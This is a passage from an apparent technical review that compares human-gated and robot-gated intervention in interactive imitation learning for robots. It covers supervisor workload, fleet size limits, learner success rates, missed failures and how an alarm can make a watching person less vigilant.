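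### Evidence on watching and on interruptions

Later studies with real people cover parts of this comparison. In the closest one, the exploration study by Jiang and colleagues, each of the 20 participants did sessions with learned requests and fixed-rule requests, and one session in which the robot never asked for help. In that session, participants had to notice trouble themselves while checking image labels.

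| | No requests | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Area explored, square metres | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests followed by useful help | | 47 percent | 63 percent |

Participants said it was hard to divide their attention between the robot and the images, and that requests helped most when they were absorbed in the images. Fewer than half of the fixed-rule requests led to useful help, but the average workload was lower than with no requests. An imperfect gate may be less tiring than none, at least for someone with a second task. Participants also watched the robot themselves, so the study doesn't show what happens when people stop watching altogether.

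Reducing the time people spend controlling a robot may not make the work feel much easier if they still have to monitor it. In the user study by Smith and colleagues, participants spent fewer steps correcting the robot with blended control than with HG-DAgger, but their workload ratings showed no clear difference. They had to watch the robot throughout in both conditions, so watching may have accounted for much of the workload. However, the statistical test was inconclusive, and a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected with 14 participants.

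Monitoring time is also a crude measure, because two people watching the same screens may not look at the same things. *Attune* (2026) presents a tool that records where operators look while they watch several robots and collects their accounts afterwards of what drew their eyes. Gaze patterns varied in its user study, and the paper notes that designers have little evidence on how a robot's behaviour attracts or releases an operator's attention.

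Fatigue is a common argument against human gating, but these experiments hardly test it. In the Fleet-DAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues cite older research on remote supervision for the claim that people tire and cannot focus well on many robots. Sessions lasted 10 to 13 minutes in the ThriftyDAgger study and 10 minutes in the study by Jiang and colleagues, while a training run can take a whole working day. If people notice less as they tire, they will catch fewer problems per hour of monitoring in the afternoon than in the morning.

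In the card game, SafeDAgger participants found about 6.4 pairs per minute of time not spent controlling a robot, compared with 6.5 for LazyDAgger and 7.6 for ThriftyDAgger. SafeDAgger interrupted people more than twice as often as LazyDAgger, but they played at almost the same speed when free. Most of the difference in card scores seems to come from how much free time each method left, with a smaller effect from how broken up that time was. These rates are calculated from averages over ten people. A card game is also easy to resume, so interruptions might slow someone writing a report a good deal more.

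### From one robot to many

With several robots, human gating at first looks better, because one person can watch more than one screen. In the 2021 study, HG-DAgger took 350 steps of attention per session for all three robots together, while ThriftyDAgger took 179 steps of control plus 7.9 switches. The break-even is about 22 steps per takeover, far below the 84 for a single robot. For LazyDAgger it is 13 and for SafeDAgger 5. ThriftyDAgger's robots also completed the task nearly twice as often, so per success its break-even is higher, at about 57 steps. (The robots moved twice as far per step in this study, which makes the comparison with the single-robot figures approximate.)

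The advantage of having one supervisor watch several robots is soon limited, because the supervisor can usually control only one at a time. HG-DAgger's participants controlled one of their three robots for 57 percent of the session, and during that time they could pay little attention to the other two. According to *ARMADA*, most systems that rely on human corrections need full-time watching, which limits them to about one operator per robot. HELP avoids this limit by having one person watch twelve robots and another do the takeovers.

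Robot gating has a limit too, which depends on how much help each robot needs. If the learner handles $R$ steps of an attempt alone and the robot waits while the supervisor switches, the largest number of robots one person can serve is

$$N_{\max} = \frac{R + C\,(L + I)}{C\,(L + I)}$$

The table applies this to ThriftyDAgger's results on the ring task and the real cable task. "After training" means the learner had stopped learning but could still call for help.

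| Task and stage | No switching cost | Switching cost of 10 steps | Switching cost of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, during training | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Ring, after training | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Cable, after training | 42 | 12 | 3.9 |

Early in training, the supervisor spends most of their time controlling robots, so faster switching between them hardly helps. Once the learner is good, most of the supervisor's time goes to switching, which includes reaching a robot and understanding its situation. After training, the cable robot needed 0.40 takeovers and 1.5 steps of control per attempt, so one person could in theory supervise 42 such robots if switching took no time, but fewer than four if each switch took 50 steps. Under human gating, a better learner needs fewer corrections, but somebody still has to watch it.

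These limits are optimistic because they assume that the supervisor is never idle and that calls never overlap. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the average load for a more realistic fleet. One robot practising a test-tube task needed 42 seconds of intervention in 1,365 seconds, or about 3 percent. Ten such robots would keep a shared operator busy 30.8 percent of the time. On three other tasks, the estimates ranged from 8.5 to 23.6 percent. The developers calculated these figures from runs with one robot and did not include the time needed to switch between robots. They also note that an average puts no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. If calls came at random, roughly three in ten on the test-tube task would arrive while the operator was busy.

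Averages like these can also hide the cost of keeping someone available. For Fleet-DAgger, Hoque and colleagues measure success by what they call return on human effort:

$$\text{ROHE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{total reward of all robots}}{1 + \text{total time spent helping}}\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of supervisors and $N$ the number of robots. The result is roughly the reward per robot divided by the helping time per supervisor. Like the burden formula, it leaves out the time supervisors spend waiting for a call, although an employer pays for that time too. Robot gating saves money only if supervisors have other useful work between calls, or enough robots to keep them occupied.

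In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, which used the largest fleet so far, adding robots to the human-gated training stage improved success at first, but the gains levelled off on two of the harder tasks, phone charging and phone packaging. Success fell on a third, stool assembly. The developers say limited human capacity to monitor and intervene is one possible explanation, along with changes in the data, but they did not test it. In the later stage, nobody supplied corrections, but operators still watched the robots for safety, and all 96 robots stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch.

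## Comparing what the learner gains from each design

A gate that saves the expert's attention is useful only if the learner still improves. The usual test is to count how often the learner completes the task alone after training. A fair comparison also requires a common budget, but researchers disagree about what to hold equal. Some run every method for the same number of robot steps, some allow the same active control time, and some count every step that a person had to watch. The choice matters because human gating requires a lot of watching, which only the last budget includes.

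### ThriftyDAgger against a person's judgement

In the ThriftyDAgger experiments, Hoque and colleagues had a real person run the human gate, which few later studies have done. They trained each interactive method for 10,000 steps on the ring task and on a second simulated task, stacking two blocks that start in random positions. The table shows how many steps the person supplied beyond the first 30 demonstrations, and how many of 100 attempts the learner then completed alone.

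| Method | Ring: human steps | Ring: successes | Blocks: human steps | Blocks: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning with extra demonstrations | 1,317 | 24 | 1,855 | 5 |
| SafeDAgger | 1,540 | 24 | 2,710 | 3 |
| LazyDAgger | 996 | 48 | 1,263 | 40 |
| HG-DAgger | 1,705 | 57 | 2,858 | 56 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 2,555 | 49 | 1,922 | 8 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 936 | 49 | 841 | 31 |
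| ThriftyDAgger | 4,153 | 73 | 4,196 | 52 |

ThriftyDAgger had 16 more successes than HG-DAgger on the ring task and four fewer on the blocks task. On the real cable task, where each method trained for 1,500 steps, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10. Only the ring difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the test attempts, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 3 to 29 percentage points. That interval doesn't account for variation between training runs, because each method was trained only once.

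Hoque and colleagues take the ring result as a sign that ThriftyDAgger's requests are as informative as the moments a person would choose. But ThriftyDAgger also used about twice as many human steps as HG-DAgger per successful training attempt, and 2.4 times as many over the whole run. To isolate the value of its timing, one would have to test its learner after 1,705 human steps.

More human data can't be the whole explanation, however. Without the novelty signal, ThriftyDAgger collected about 50 percent more human steps than HG-DAgger on the ring task, yet its learner did slightly worse than HG-DAgger's. On the blocks, full ThriftyDAgger used nearly 50 percent more human steps than HG-DAgger for about the same result. The content of the takeovers evidently matters too. On the ring task, ThriftyDAgger's takeovers lasted 49 steps on average, more than half the length of a full demonstration,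 while HG-DAgger's lasted 14. A long takeover is more likely to show the learner both the recovery and the rest of the task.

The closest match in human effort is between HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger on the blocks task. Both trained for 10,000 steps, and the person controlled the arm for 2,858 steps with HG-DAgger and 2,710 with SafeDAgger. The learner then succeeded 56 times with HG-DAgger and three times with SafeDAgger. Here, a person's judgement worked far better than a poor automatic gate, and SafeDAgger also interrupted the person 574 times.

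If watching counts as effort, ThriftyDAgger did better than HG-DAgger on the ring task. It required less human attention according to the break-even calculation, unless switching was very slow, and its learner finished with a higher success rate.

### Counting watching as involvement

Cai and colleagues accounted for this monitoring effort when they tested AIM, the method that learns its gate from one or two supervised runs. They allowed each method 2,000 "expert-involved" steps. Every step of a human-gated method counts toward that limit because somebody has to watch it, whereas for a robot-gated method, essentially only the steps that the expert controls count.

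The learner drove a simulated car through traffic to a destination. Cai and colleagues trained it on 50 road maps and tested it on 50 others. They ran the training five times for each method and averaged the results of the best version from each run.

| Method | Expert steps | Total steps | Success rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 |
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 0.61 |
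| Ensemble-DAgger | 2,000 | 3,600 | 0.60 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 0.58 |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 0.82 |

AIM's learner nearly matched the trained program that served as the expert, which scored 0.84. But HG-DAgger had to stop after 2,000 steps of driving in total, while AIM's learner drove for 7,700 and received about twice as many expert steps. This comparison is reasonable if an hour of watching burdens the expert as much as an hour of driving, and being interrupted adds no burden. If watching adds little burden, for instance because a safety driver has to be in the car anyway, the budget ends HG-DAgger's training much too early.

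Ensemble-DAgger calls the expert when several copies of the policy disagree by more than a fixed amount. It and ThriftyDAgger, the two older robot gates in this comparison, used more than twice as many expert steps as the human-gated HG-DAgger and did no better. The budget counted watching against HG-DAgger but did not count switching against the two robot gates.

Cai and colleagues also ran a navigation task in which the learner crosses rooms and opens doors to reach a goal. HG-DAgger reached a success rate of 0.20, Ensemble-DAgger 0.38, ThriftyDAgger 0.42 and AIM 0.63. AIM used about 400 expert steps, a fifth of what the other two robot gates used. HG-DAgger collected only about 200 before reaching its limit of 2,000 steps.

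Further measurements suggest that AIM's advantage over human gating comes mostly from not needing the expert to watch between interventions. Cai and colleagues compared AIM with PVP, a human-gated method that also learns a value function from the expert's interventions. They measured how often each learner's action differed too much from the expert's in states where the expert would brake or turn sharply. After about 5,000 steps of driving, the two learners were almost equally accurate in those states. Cai and colleagues then trained new policies from scratch on the expert steps that each method had collected. Policies trained on equal numbers of expert steps had nearly the same success rates. So AIM requested help at moments about as useful for training as those the human experts chose.

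The "human" gate in these experiments was a program, though, and it decided when to take over using the same action-difference test that AIM uses to label its training examples. AIM's gate was therefore learning to predict the results of a test already built into its training. A real supervisor doesn't follow such a rule, and she can't see the car's next steering command before the car carries it out.

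### Equal control time on real robots

Heo and colleagues ran a test closer to practice, with a real robot and a real operator. The robot had to push a cube past a line on the lower or upper shelf of a fixture, then withdraw and return to its starting position. Every method started from the same cloned policy and added nearly the same amount of active human control, about 115 seconds on the lower shelf and 128 on the upper. Under human gating, the operator took over when she thought that letting the robot continue threatened the task, safety or the quality of the movement. She could not see the automatic gate's score.

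| How the extra data were chosen | Lower shelf, success (%) | Upper shelf, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | 58 | 46 |
| Random moments, matched to phases of the task | 62 | 60 |
| Uncertainty about the phase, ignoring normal transitions | 62 | 52 |
| Operator's judgement | 72 | 68 |
| Disagreement between overlapping action sequences | 82 | 72 |
| Disagreement among three policies | 84 | 68 |
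| MoE-DAgger | 84 | 78 |

The third row is MoE-DAgger's own signal without the part that recognises ordinary transitions between phases. That gate tended to call the operator at harmless moments, and it did worse than letting her decide when to intervene. The three better gates matched or beat her. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, so MoE-DAgger's lead of 10 to 12 points could be due to chance. Each method also collected only one set of corrections per task, and another set might have changed the order.

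The learner trained on the operator's corrections also learned most of the task. It completed the whole movement without a collision in 98 percent of trials on the lower shelf and 92 percent on the upper, compared with 100 and 98 percent for MoE-DAgger. The operator's learner lost most of its points by leaving the cube short of the line. On average, its cube stopped about two millimetres past the line on the lower shelf and two millimetres short of it on the upper, so the cube must have stopped close to the line in many trials.

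Comparing designs at equal control time favors human gating, because control time leaves out the time the operator spends watching. It also favors MoE-DAgger, because it leaves out the work needed to mark the phases in the training data.

*AutoIntervene* compared manual and automatic switching on seven tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a towel or packing a box. To keep the number of attempts equal, both methods kept the corrections from five successful attempts per task in each of two rounds. The learner then succeeded alone in 68.6 percent of trials after training with manual switching and 80.0 percent after training with automatic switching. Operators also controlled the robot for less time with automatic switching, an average of 122.9 seconds per task compared with 179.9.

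The lead varied by task. Manual switching won by only one trial in 25 on each of two tasks, handing over a wooden potato and folding a towel. Automatic switching won by six trials on each of two others, putting a folded towel in a bag and putting one in a box. Automatic switching did not always need less of the operator's time when it won. On the box task it used 112 seconds, against 83 for manual switching.

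The developers attribute much of the difference to handback. An operator who decides when to stop may carry on after the robot has recovered, so the recording includes movements the learner could already perform. Those movements then take up training samples that could have gone to the correction. This explanation is plausible and fits the longer control time, but the experiment doesn't confirm it, because the manual condition left both takeover and handback to the operator. A third condition, with manual takeover and automatic handback, would have shown which decision caused the difference.

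### Takeovers that come too early or too late

The start of a takeover affects the training data in a similar way. Suppose a robot reliably reaches for a drawer but fumbles the grasp. If the expert takes over at the start of the attempt, much of the recording shows reaching, which the learner doesn't need. If she waits until the grasp has failed, the recording shows her undoing the failure. That can teach recovery, but the learner may never see a proper grasp from the position where its reach normally ends.

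Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of timing alone. In a simulated drawer task with an object in an unfamiliar pose, an expert program took over at one of six fixed steps. Each version of the policy then trained on the same number of expert actions. The success rate rose from 42 percent when the expert took over immediately to 78 percent when it took over at step 80.

The fixed budget helps to explain the size of the effect. Imagine that the task takes 150 steps and the budget is 3,000 expert steps. Taking over at the start yields 20 recordings, each containing one grasp. Taking over at step 80 leaves 70 expert steps per attempt, enough for about 43 recordings. The learner sees the difficult part more than twice as often for the same control time. (The task length and budget are invented.)

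But those 43 attempts total 6,450 steps, against 3,000 for the 20 full demonstrations. Somebody has to watch the additional steps under human gating but not under robot gating, provided the gate calls for help at the right moment. Good timing is therefore more valuable for a robot gate if the budget includes time spent watching.

TimelyDAgger, Zhao and colleagues' method, tries to find that moment automatically. It works with vision-language-action models, in which one part interprets the camera images and instruction, then passes a list of numbers, called features, to a second part that generates the actions. The monitor reads these features. Zhao and colleagues chose them because the images can look unfamiliar well before the robot needs help, while the actions may look wrong only after a mistake.

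The monitor first learns what the features look like in demonstrations. It computes their mean $\mu$ and uses principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most, to describe their usual variation. The score for a new feature vector $z$ is the part that this variation can't account for:

$$s = \lVert (I-P)(z-\mu) \rVert_2$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $P$ keeps only the usual directions, so $I-P$ removes them. Suppose there were three features, each with a mean of zero, and that in the demonstrations the first two varied widely while the third hardly changed. A new vector of (5, −2, 3) would score 3, because $I-P$ would remove the first two numbers. The system records the highest score from each of a set of successful attempts and sets the threshold at a high percentile of those scores.

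When the score exceeds the threshold, the expert takes over and finishes the attempt. The system then uses her first few actions to judge whether it called at the right time:

- If she starts by substantially reversing the robot's last movement, the call probably came too late, and the threshold goes down.
- If she reverses nothing and the learner would have acted much as she did, the call probably came too early, and the threshold goes up.
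- Otherwise, the threshold stays the same.

The update is $\gamma_{\text{new}} = \gamma\,e^{-\beta y}$, where $\gamma$ is the threshold, $\beta$ sets the size of the change, and $y$ is 1 for a late call, −1 for an early one and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 0.1$, a threshold of 10 would fall to 9.05 after a late call or rise to 11.05 after an early one. On the two tasks where Zhao and colleagues compared them, adjusting the threshold led to a higher success rate than keeping it fixed.

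The rule assumes that the expert's first moves are purposeful. If a person backed the arm away just to get a better view, a well-timed call would look late, and the robot would call sooner next time. The simulations used a program as the expert, so they don't show how often people do this.

Zhao and colleagues tested the whole TimelyDAgger method in 15 combinations of task and model. They trained each policy under narrow conditions and then changed the position, pose or identity of an object, so they knew which part of the task the learner had to relearn. The number of expert actions was the same for all methods. TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of the 15 combinations and averaged 70 percent, compared with 52 for Diff-DAgger, 49 for full demonstrations and 47 for human gating.

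They also measured the share of the expert's actions that showed the part the learner had to relearn. When the task was stacking a green cube, this share was 88 percent for TimelyDAgger, 49 percent for full demonstrations and 24 percent for human gating. The success rates were 81, 49 and 29 percent, respectively. The two measures usually moved together in the other combinations too, which supports the idea that timing matters because it changes the content of the data.

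### Programs standing in for the supervisor

The low score for human gating in that test may reflect how the supervisor was simulated. A preset rule made the supervisor take over when the robot failed, so it was late by design. In 12 of the 15 combinations, its learner did worse than one trained on ordinary demonstrations.

Real operators have done better than that. In Heo and colleagues' test, the operator's corrections led to 72 and 68 percent success, compared with 58 and 46 percent for demonstrations that took the same control time. On AutoIntervene's seven tasks, manual switching reached 68.6 percent and additional demonstrations reached 56.0 percent, although the demonstrations took more than twice as long to record. Operators who react late can compensate by rewinding the robot, as Zhu and colleagues' operators did.

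Zhao and colleagues' test on a real robot supports the same conclusion. The robot had to pick up a cable, pass it from one gripper to the other and plug it into a board that had moved from its usual place. TimelyDAgger came first at both new board positions. Human gating came second and full demonstrations last, whereas those two usually ranked the other way round in simulation. Late takeovers still had a drawback, since the expert had to realign the connector and try again after an error. The results come from "selected sequences" of 30 consecutive trials per method, and the paper doesn't explain the selection, so the ranking is tentative.

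Cai and colleagues' simulated human has a different fault. It reacts instantly to a single action and never overlooks one. They had a fair reason to use a program, since experiments with people take a long time and vary a lot between trials. The *Q-OIL* study, which checked how well different rules predicted when the eight participants took over, shows what can be lost by replacing people with a program.

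| Rule for predicting takeovers | Share of predictions that were right (%) | Share of real takeover steps caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at people's overall rate | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| The robot's current action is poor | 11.4 | 44.9 |
| Progress has stalled | 17.5 | 60.6 |

Like the rule in the AIM experiments, the second rule judges one action at a time. The second rule was only slightly more precise than guessing. The progress rule was more precise, but more than 80% of its predictions were still wrong.

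The choice of rule also changed which learning method appeared to be best. Four people supervised six methods on two tasks, and the developers repeated the experiment with simulated supervisors. The six methods ranked in the same order under the progress rule as they did with real people. The rule based on poor actions favoured HG-DAgger, and random takeovers favoured HIL-SERL, which had failed to learn in time with real people. All six methods were human-gated, so the experiment didn't compare human with robot gating. But if a simulated supervisor can change the ranking of methods that use the same kind of gate, it could easily distort a comparison between gates.

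Programs also tend to give better corrections than people do. In the *Q-OIL* study, the average human action implied a path to the goal about three times as long as the best action did during takeovers, and about twice as long during demonstrations. In 30 percent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. An expert program trained for 20 million steps, like the one in the AIM experiments, gives the learner much cleaner data. This helps every interactive method, so it may not change how they rank, but the success rates are probably higher than a learner would reach with a human teacher.

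These faults can favour either design. Human gating looks better than it should when the supervisor never misses a bad action, and worse when the supervisor waits for failure. AIM's gate also has an advantage because the rule it predicts is already available to it. The table separates comparisons in which a person ran the human gate from those in which a program did. Each comparison uses the paper's own robot gate.

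| Comparison | Who ran the human gate | What was equal | Human gate (%) | Robot gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger, ring | A person | Total steps | 57 | 73 |
| ThriftyDAgger, blocks | A person | Total steps | 56 | 52 |
| ThriftyDAgger, real cable | A person | Total steps | 67 | 80 |
| MoE-DAgger, lower shelf | A person | Control time | 72 | 84 |
| MoE-DAgger, upper shelf | A person | Control time | 68 | 78 |
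| AutoIntervene, seven tasks | A person | Attempts kept | 69 | 80 |
| AIM, driving | A program | Steps watched or controlled | 61 | 82 |
| AIM, rooms and doors | A program | Steps watched or controlled | 20 | 63 |
| TimelyDAgger, 15 simulated combinations | A program | Expert actions | 47 | 70 |

Compared with a human gate operated by a person, the robot gate's result ranged from 4 points worse to 16 points better. Compared with one operated by a program, it was 21 to 43 points better. The tasks and budgets differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the use of programs in place of people, but the largest reported advantages of robot gating all come from comparisons with programs. Some studies don't compare the two designs. Li and colleagues, for example, had a real person correct their physical robot, but compared their gate only with other automatic ones.

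In experiments with real people, well-designed robot gates did modestly better than human gates. Each result comes from the paper that introduced the winning gate, and weaker robot gates in the same experiments often did worse than the human gate. None of the experiments kept the person's total attention, including watching and switching, equal under both designs and then tested the learner alone.

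## How each design misses failures

A missed failure is one that a takeover could have prevented, had one begun in time. Suppose the arm in the ring task grips the ring by its edge and the ring starts to slip. Under human gating, the supervisor may notice too late or not at all, or may see the ring slipping and wait because the arm has recovered from worse. Under robot gating, the warning signal may stay below its threshold or cross it too late. Even a timely call for help fails if the supervisor is busy with another robot.

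An attempt can fail even when the gate doesn't miss the problem. *Body and Soul* (2026) describes tests in which an AI model supervised a robot policy. The policy failed in 48 scenes both with and without supervision, and the supervisor had intervened in 46 of them. It had also intervened in all 11 scenes that the policy completed alone but failed under supervision. The corrective grasp, the retry or the handoff after the intervention usually went wrong. Preventing such failures requires better corrections, and a more sensitive gate could add to them.

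### What training attempts suggest about misses

In the ThriftyDAgger experiments, Hoque and colleagues recorded how many training attempts succeeded with an expert available to help. Since the expert could do both tasks, an unsuccessful attempt is a rough sign that help came too late, ended too soon or never came.

| Method | Ring task, completed | Block stacking, completed |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 83 of 83 (100%) | 124 of 125 (99%) |
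| ThriftyDAgger | 76 of 86 (88%) | 111 of 120 (93%) |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 72 of 81 (89%) | 47 of 79 (59%) |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 62 of 80 (78%) | 23 of 69 (33%) |
| SafeDAgger | 48 of 73 (66%) | 27 of 68 (40%) |
| LazyDAgger | 37 of 67 (55%) | 36 of 75 (48%) |

Across the two tasks, 1 of 208 attempts failed under HG-DAgger, where a person watches the robot, compared with 19 of 206 under ThriftyDAgger's gate. That difference is too large to be due to chance. On the real cable task, HG-DAgger succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts and ThriftyDAgger in 19 of 21, but these are too few attempts to show which is more reliable.

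Removing either novelty or risk from ThriftyDAgger lowered its success on the block task, which suggests that the two signals catch different kinds of trouble. It completed 93 percent of attempts with both signals, 59 percent without risk, and 33 percent without novelty. However, each version trained its own learner, so part of the drop may come from weaker learners that got into trouble more often.

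These counts are only a rough sign of misses, for several reasons:

- Every simulated attempt ended after 175 steps, so some may have run out of time while the expert was still correcting them.
- A gate can call often and still lose the attempt. SafeDAgger failed in 25 ring attempts despite calling the expert more than four times per attempt on average. Since its takeovers were very short, early handback is a likelier cause than a silent gate.
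- The simulation waited for the expert, so a slow response did no harm.
- A completed attempt can still contain a miss, such as a scratched cylinder.

The set-up also suited human gating, because the expert knew the task, watched a single robot and had no other work. The 83 successes therefore show what an attentive person can do under good conditions, but we can't tell from them what she would catch after six hours or with a dozen robots to watch.

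Misses may also matter less as the learner improves. Hoque and colleagues tested the trained learners on 20 more ring attempts, with help again available. HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger completed all 20, SafeDAgger 17 and LazyDAgger 11. A perfect score in 20 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent.

### People who notice late, or notice and wait

Other studies show people doing much worse than that expert. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (Kawai, Lala and colleagues, 2024) describes a conversation robot, shown as an on-screen character, that listens while a person talks about a topic such as a recent holiday. A remote operator could take over and speak through the character. In pilot sessions, the researchers told operators to do so whenever they felt the conversation was breaking down or the speaker was losing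 interest. Nearly half of the operators never took over, even during long silences.

Kawai and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The operators were new to the system, they may have felt it was rude to interrupt, and some may have been unable to tell when to step in. Politeness should matter less with a robot arm, but the other two reasons could apply to any new supervisor.

The next version displayed a prompt when, for instance, the speaker had been silent for more than four seconds or had given two very short replies in a row. The operator took over in 16 of 20 conversations, with a median of 4.5 takeovers in eight minutes. This doesn't show that the prompts reduced the reluctance, because one operator handled all 20 conversations, knew the study's aim and could act only when prompted.

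Hesitation also occurs in driving simulators. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, had people supervise a simulated car on a highway, at a roundabout and at an intersection. Sometimes the experts did not react in time. Sometimes they could see the car slowly making a mistake but waited to see whether it would recover, and sometimes they took over too late to prevent a crash. After each takeover, the expert rated how far things had gone:

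1. The car has made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation.
2. It has made a serious mistake, for example one that will lead to a crash within ten steps.
3. The attempt will end at once unless somebody intervenes.
4. The car has already crashed, or the expert has taken over but can't save the attempt.

Only level 4 counts as a missed failure here, but a growing share of level 3 would be a useful early warning. The learner also learns less from late takeovers. Zhu, Meger and Dudek trained HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid, with a program as the expert, using equal amounts of expert data but different delays. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays.

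How long people wait before intervening depends partly on experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Everyone saw the same recorded run of each tunnel and could intervene once, by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The 11 novices intervened earliest, usually in response to visible cues such as the robot stopping or being close to a wall. The 11 people with some experience and the five experienced operators gave the robot more time to free itself.

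Either habit can make people miss failures. Waiting works in a tunnel, where a stuck robot stays stuck, but there is no time to wait when a ring is slipping. Relying on visible cues fails when the robot looks fine. In one of the tunnels, the robot reached an intersection and took a long passage it had already explored instead of a short new one. It was moving smoothly, and only a few of the 27 participants noticed and corrected the mistake. The participants in the *Q-OIL* study, who tended to step in when progress stalled, might well have missed it too.

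Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their skill. Among the 19 who rated their confidence from 1 to 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced operators 6.8 and those with intermediate experience 4.2. Yet the robot did not cover a significantly larger area after a novice intervened than when it continued alone. Most participants, especially novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help.

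A person may also not see a mistake until the robot has partly made it. With action chunking, the arm can be well into a bad movement before the consequences are visible. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) presents a system that shows the operator the planned movement in the real workspace before the robot moves, which gives her time to intervene if she can recognise a bad plan.

### Gates that stay silent

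A gate can miss something obvious. In the driving case from Cai and colleagues, the car ahead swerved and the uncertainty gate did not request help. That gate measures whether several copies of the policy disagree, but the copies can agree and still be wrong. If all of them have learned to hold their speed behind another car, they may all hold it even as that car swerves. Lowering the threshold would not reliably fix this, because the signal contains little information about the danger.

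This single case doesn't show how often such gates fail, and Cai and colleagues smoothed the plotted signal over 20 steps, which would flatten a brief spike. But they found a similar pattern over whole training runs. In states where the expert would brake or steer sharply, learners trained with the two uncertainty-based gates kept departing from the expert's action more often than AIM's learner did. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the learners' actions rather than the gates' calls for help.

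*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a detector, STAC, that looks for plans that change erratically from one moment to the next. On a task in which a robot had to cover an object, STAC caught only 12 percent of the failures in which the policy kept steadily doing the wrong thing. Sentinel, which combines STAC with a vision-language model that checks the robot's progress, caught 88 percent, with 11 percent false alarms.

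A gate can also request help too late. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. On a real stove task, it caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in eight successful attempts. The median warning came two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt, which is too short for anyone not already at the controls to intervene. If the operator stopped the attempt late, it may already have been too late to correct the robot when the warning came.

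Detecting a failure does not guarantee that it can be prevented. *RESCUE* (2026) tested this by comparing 1,562 attempts with 128,340 alternative continuations of them. Whether an attempt could still succeed depended on the kind of intervention available. Some monitors that scored best on standard measures of detection and timing were not worth acting on once false alarms and interventions were penalized.

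### What a second detector adds

Since people and gates overlook different things, it seems natural to use both. How much this helps depends on how far their blind spots overlap. If $m_G$ is the share of failures the gate misses, and $c$ is the share of those that the watcher also misses, the share that gets past both is

$$m_{\text{joint}} = m_G \times c$$

The rates in this example are invented. A gate catches 90 percent of failures, so it misses 100 in every 1,000. A watcher catches 95 percent on her own when she is alert, but only 60 percent when she relies on the alarm. Assume she answers every alarm in time.

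If the supervisor's misses are independent of the gate's, she overlooks the same share, $c$, of the failures the gate misses as of those it catches. Out of every 1,000 failures, 5 get past both when she is alert ($c = 0.05$) and 40 when she relies on the alarm ($c = 0.40$).

Now suppose the gate's and the watcher's misses overlap as much as possible. An alert watcher misses 50 of 1,000 failures, and all 50 are among the 100 that the gate misses. A relying watcher misses 400, including all 100 that the gate misses.

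| Failures missed per 1,000 (invented rates) | Watcher alone | With the gate, independent misses | With the gate, complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert watcher | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Watcher relying on the alarm | 400 | 40 | 100 |

A fair comparison is between an alert watcher without a gate and a watcher who relies on one, because adding the gate may change her behaviour. If their misses are independent, the gate and the relying watcher together miss 40 failures, compared with 50 for the alert watcher alone, which is a small gain for a gate that catches 90 percent. If their misses overlap completely, they miss 100, twice as many as the alert watcher alone. Adding the gate reduces misses only if $c$ is below 0.5, which means the relying watcher has to catch more than half of the failures the gate misses.

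Real overlap probably lies somewhere in between. Some failures, such as a robot moving smoothly towards the wrong place, are hard for either the gate or a person to detect. A gate that monitors progress may respond to the same stalls that people notice. A gate trained on a supervisor's takeovers, as in several hybrid schemes, is likely to miss the same failures she does. This overlap matters more than a few points of accuracy. For the relying watcher, raising the gate's accuracy from 90 to 95 percent would halve the joint misses if she still overlooked the same share of the failures it missed. But if the gate improved only on failures she would have caught anyway, the joint misses would not fall.

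Unanswered calls add to these totals. If nobody watches and the supervisor fails to respond in time to 5 percent of the gate's calls, another 45 failures in 1,000 get through, for a total of 145.

### Why an alarm can make a person less watchful

The drop from 95 to 60 percent is invented, but there are good reasons to expect some drop. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase et al., 2025) reviews 52 papers on how people work with automation in settings such as driving, aviation and nuclear power. People can become complacent and assume the system works without checking. They can also lose the skill to take over because they rarely practice it. One pattern in this research is that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at noticing and handling failures.

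A gate also changes how often a supervisor has to catch a failure without an alarm. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts in a ten-hour day and ten of them go wrong. Without a gate, the supervisor sees a failure about once an hour. With a gate that catches 90 percent of failures, only one a day occurs without an alarm. Nearly all the time she spends watching between alarms is then unnecessary, so it is reasonable for her to look away more often. She may even take the absence of an alarm as evidence that all is well. Vu and colleagues point out that people who trust a system to report critical situations can concentrate on other tasks. Robot-gated designs are meant to make this possible, but it becomes a problem when the safety of the system still depends on people watching.

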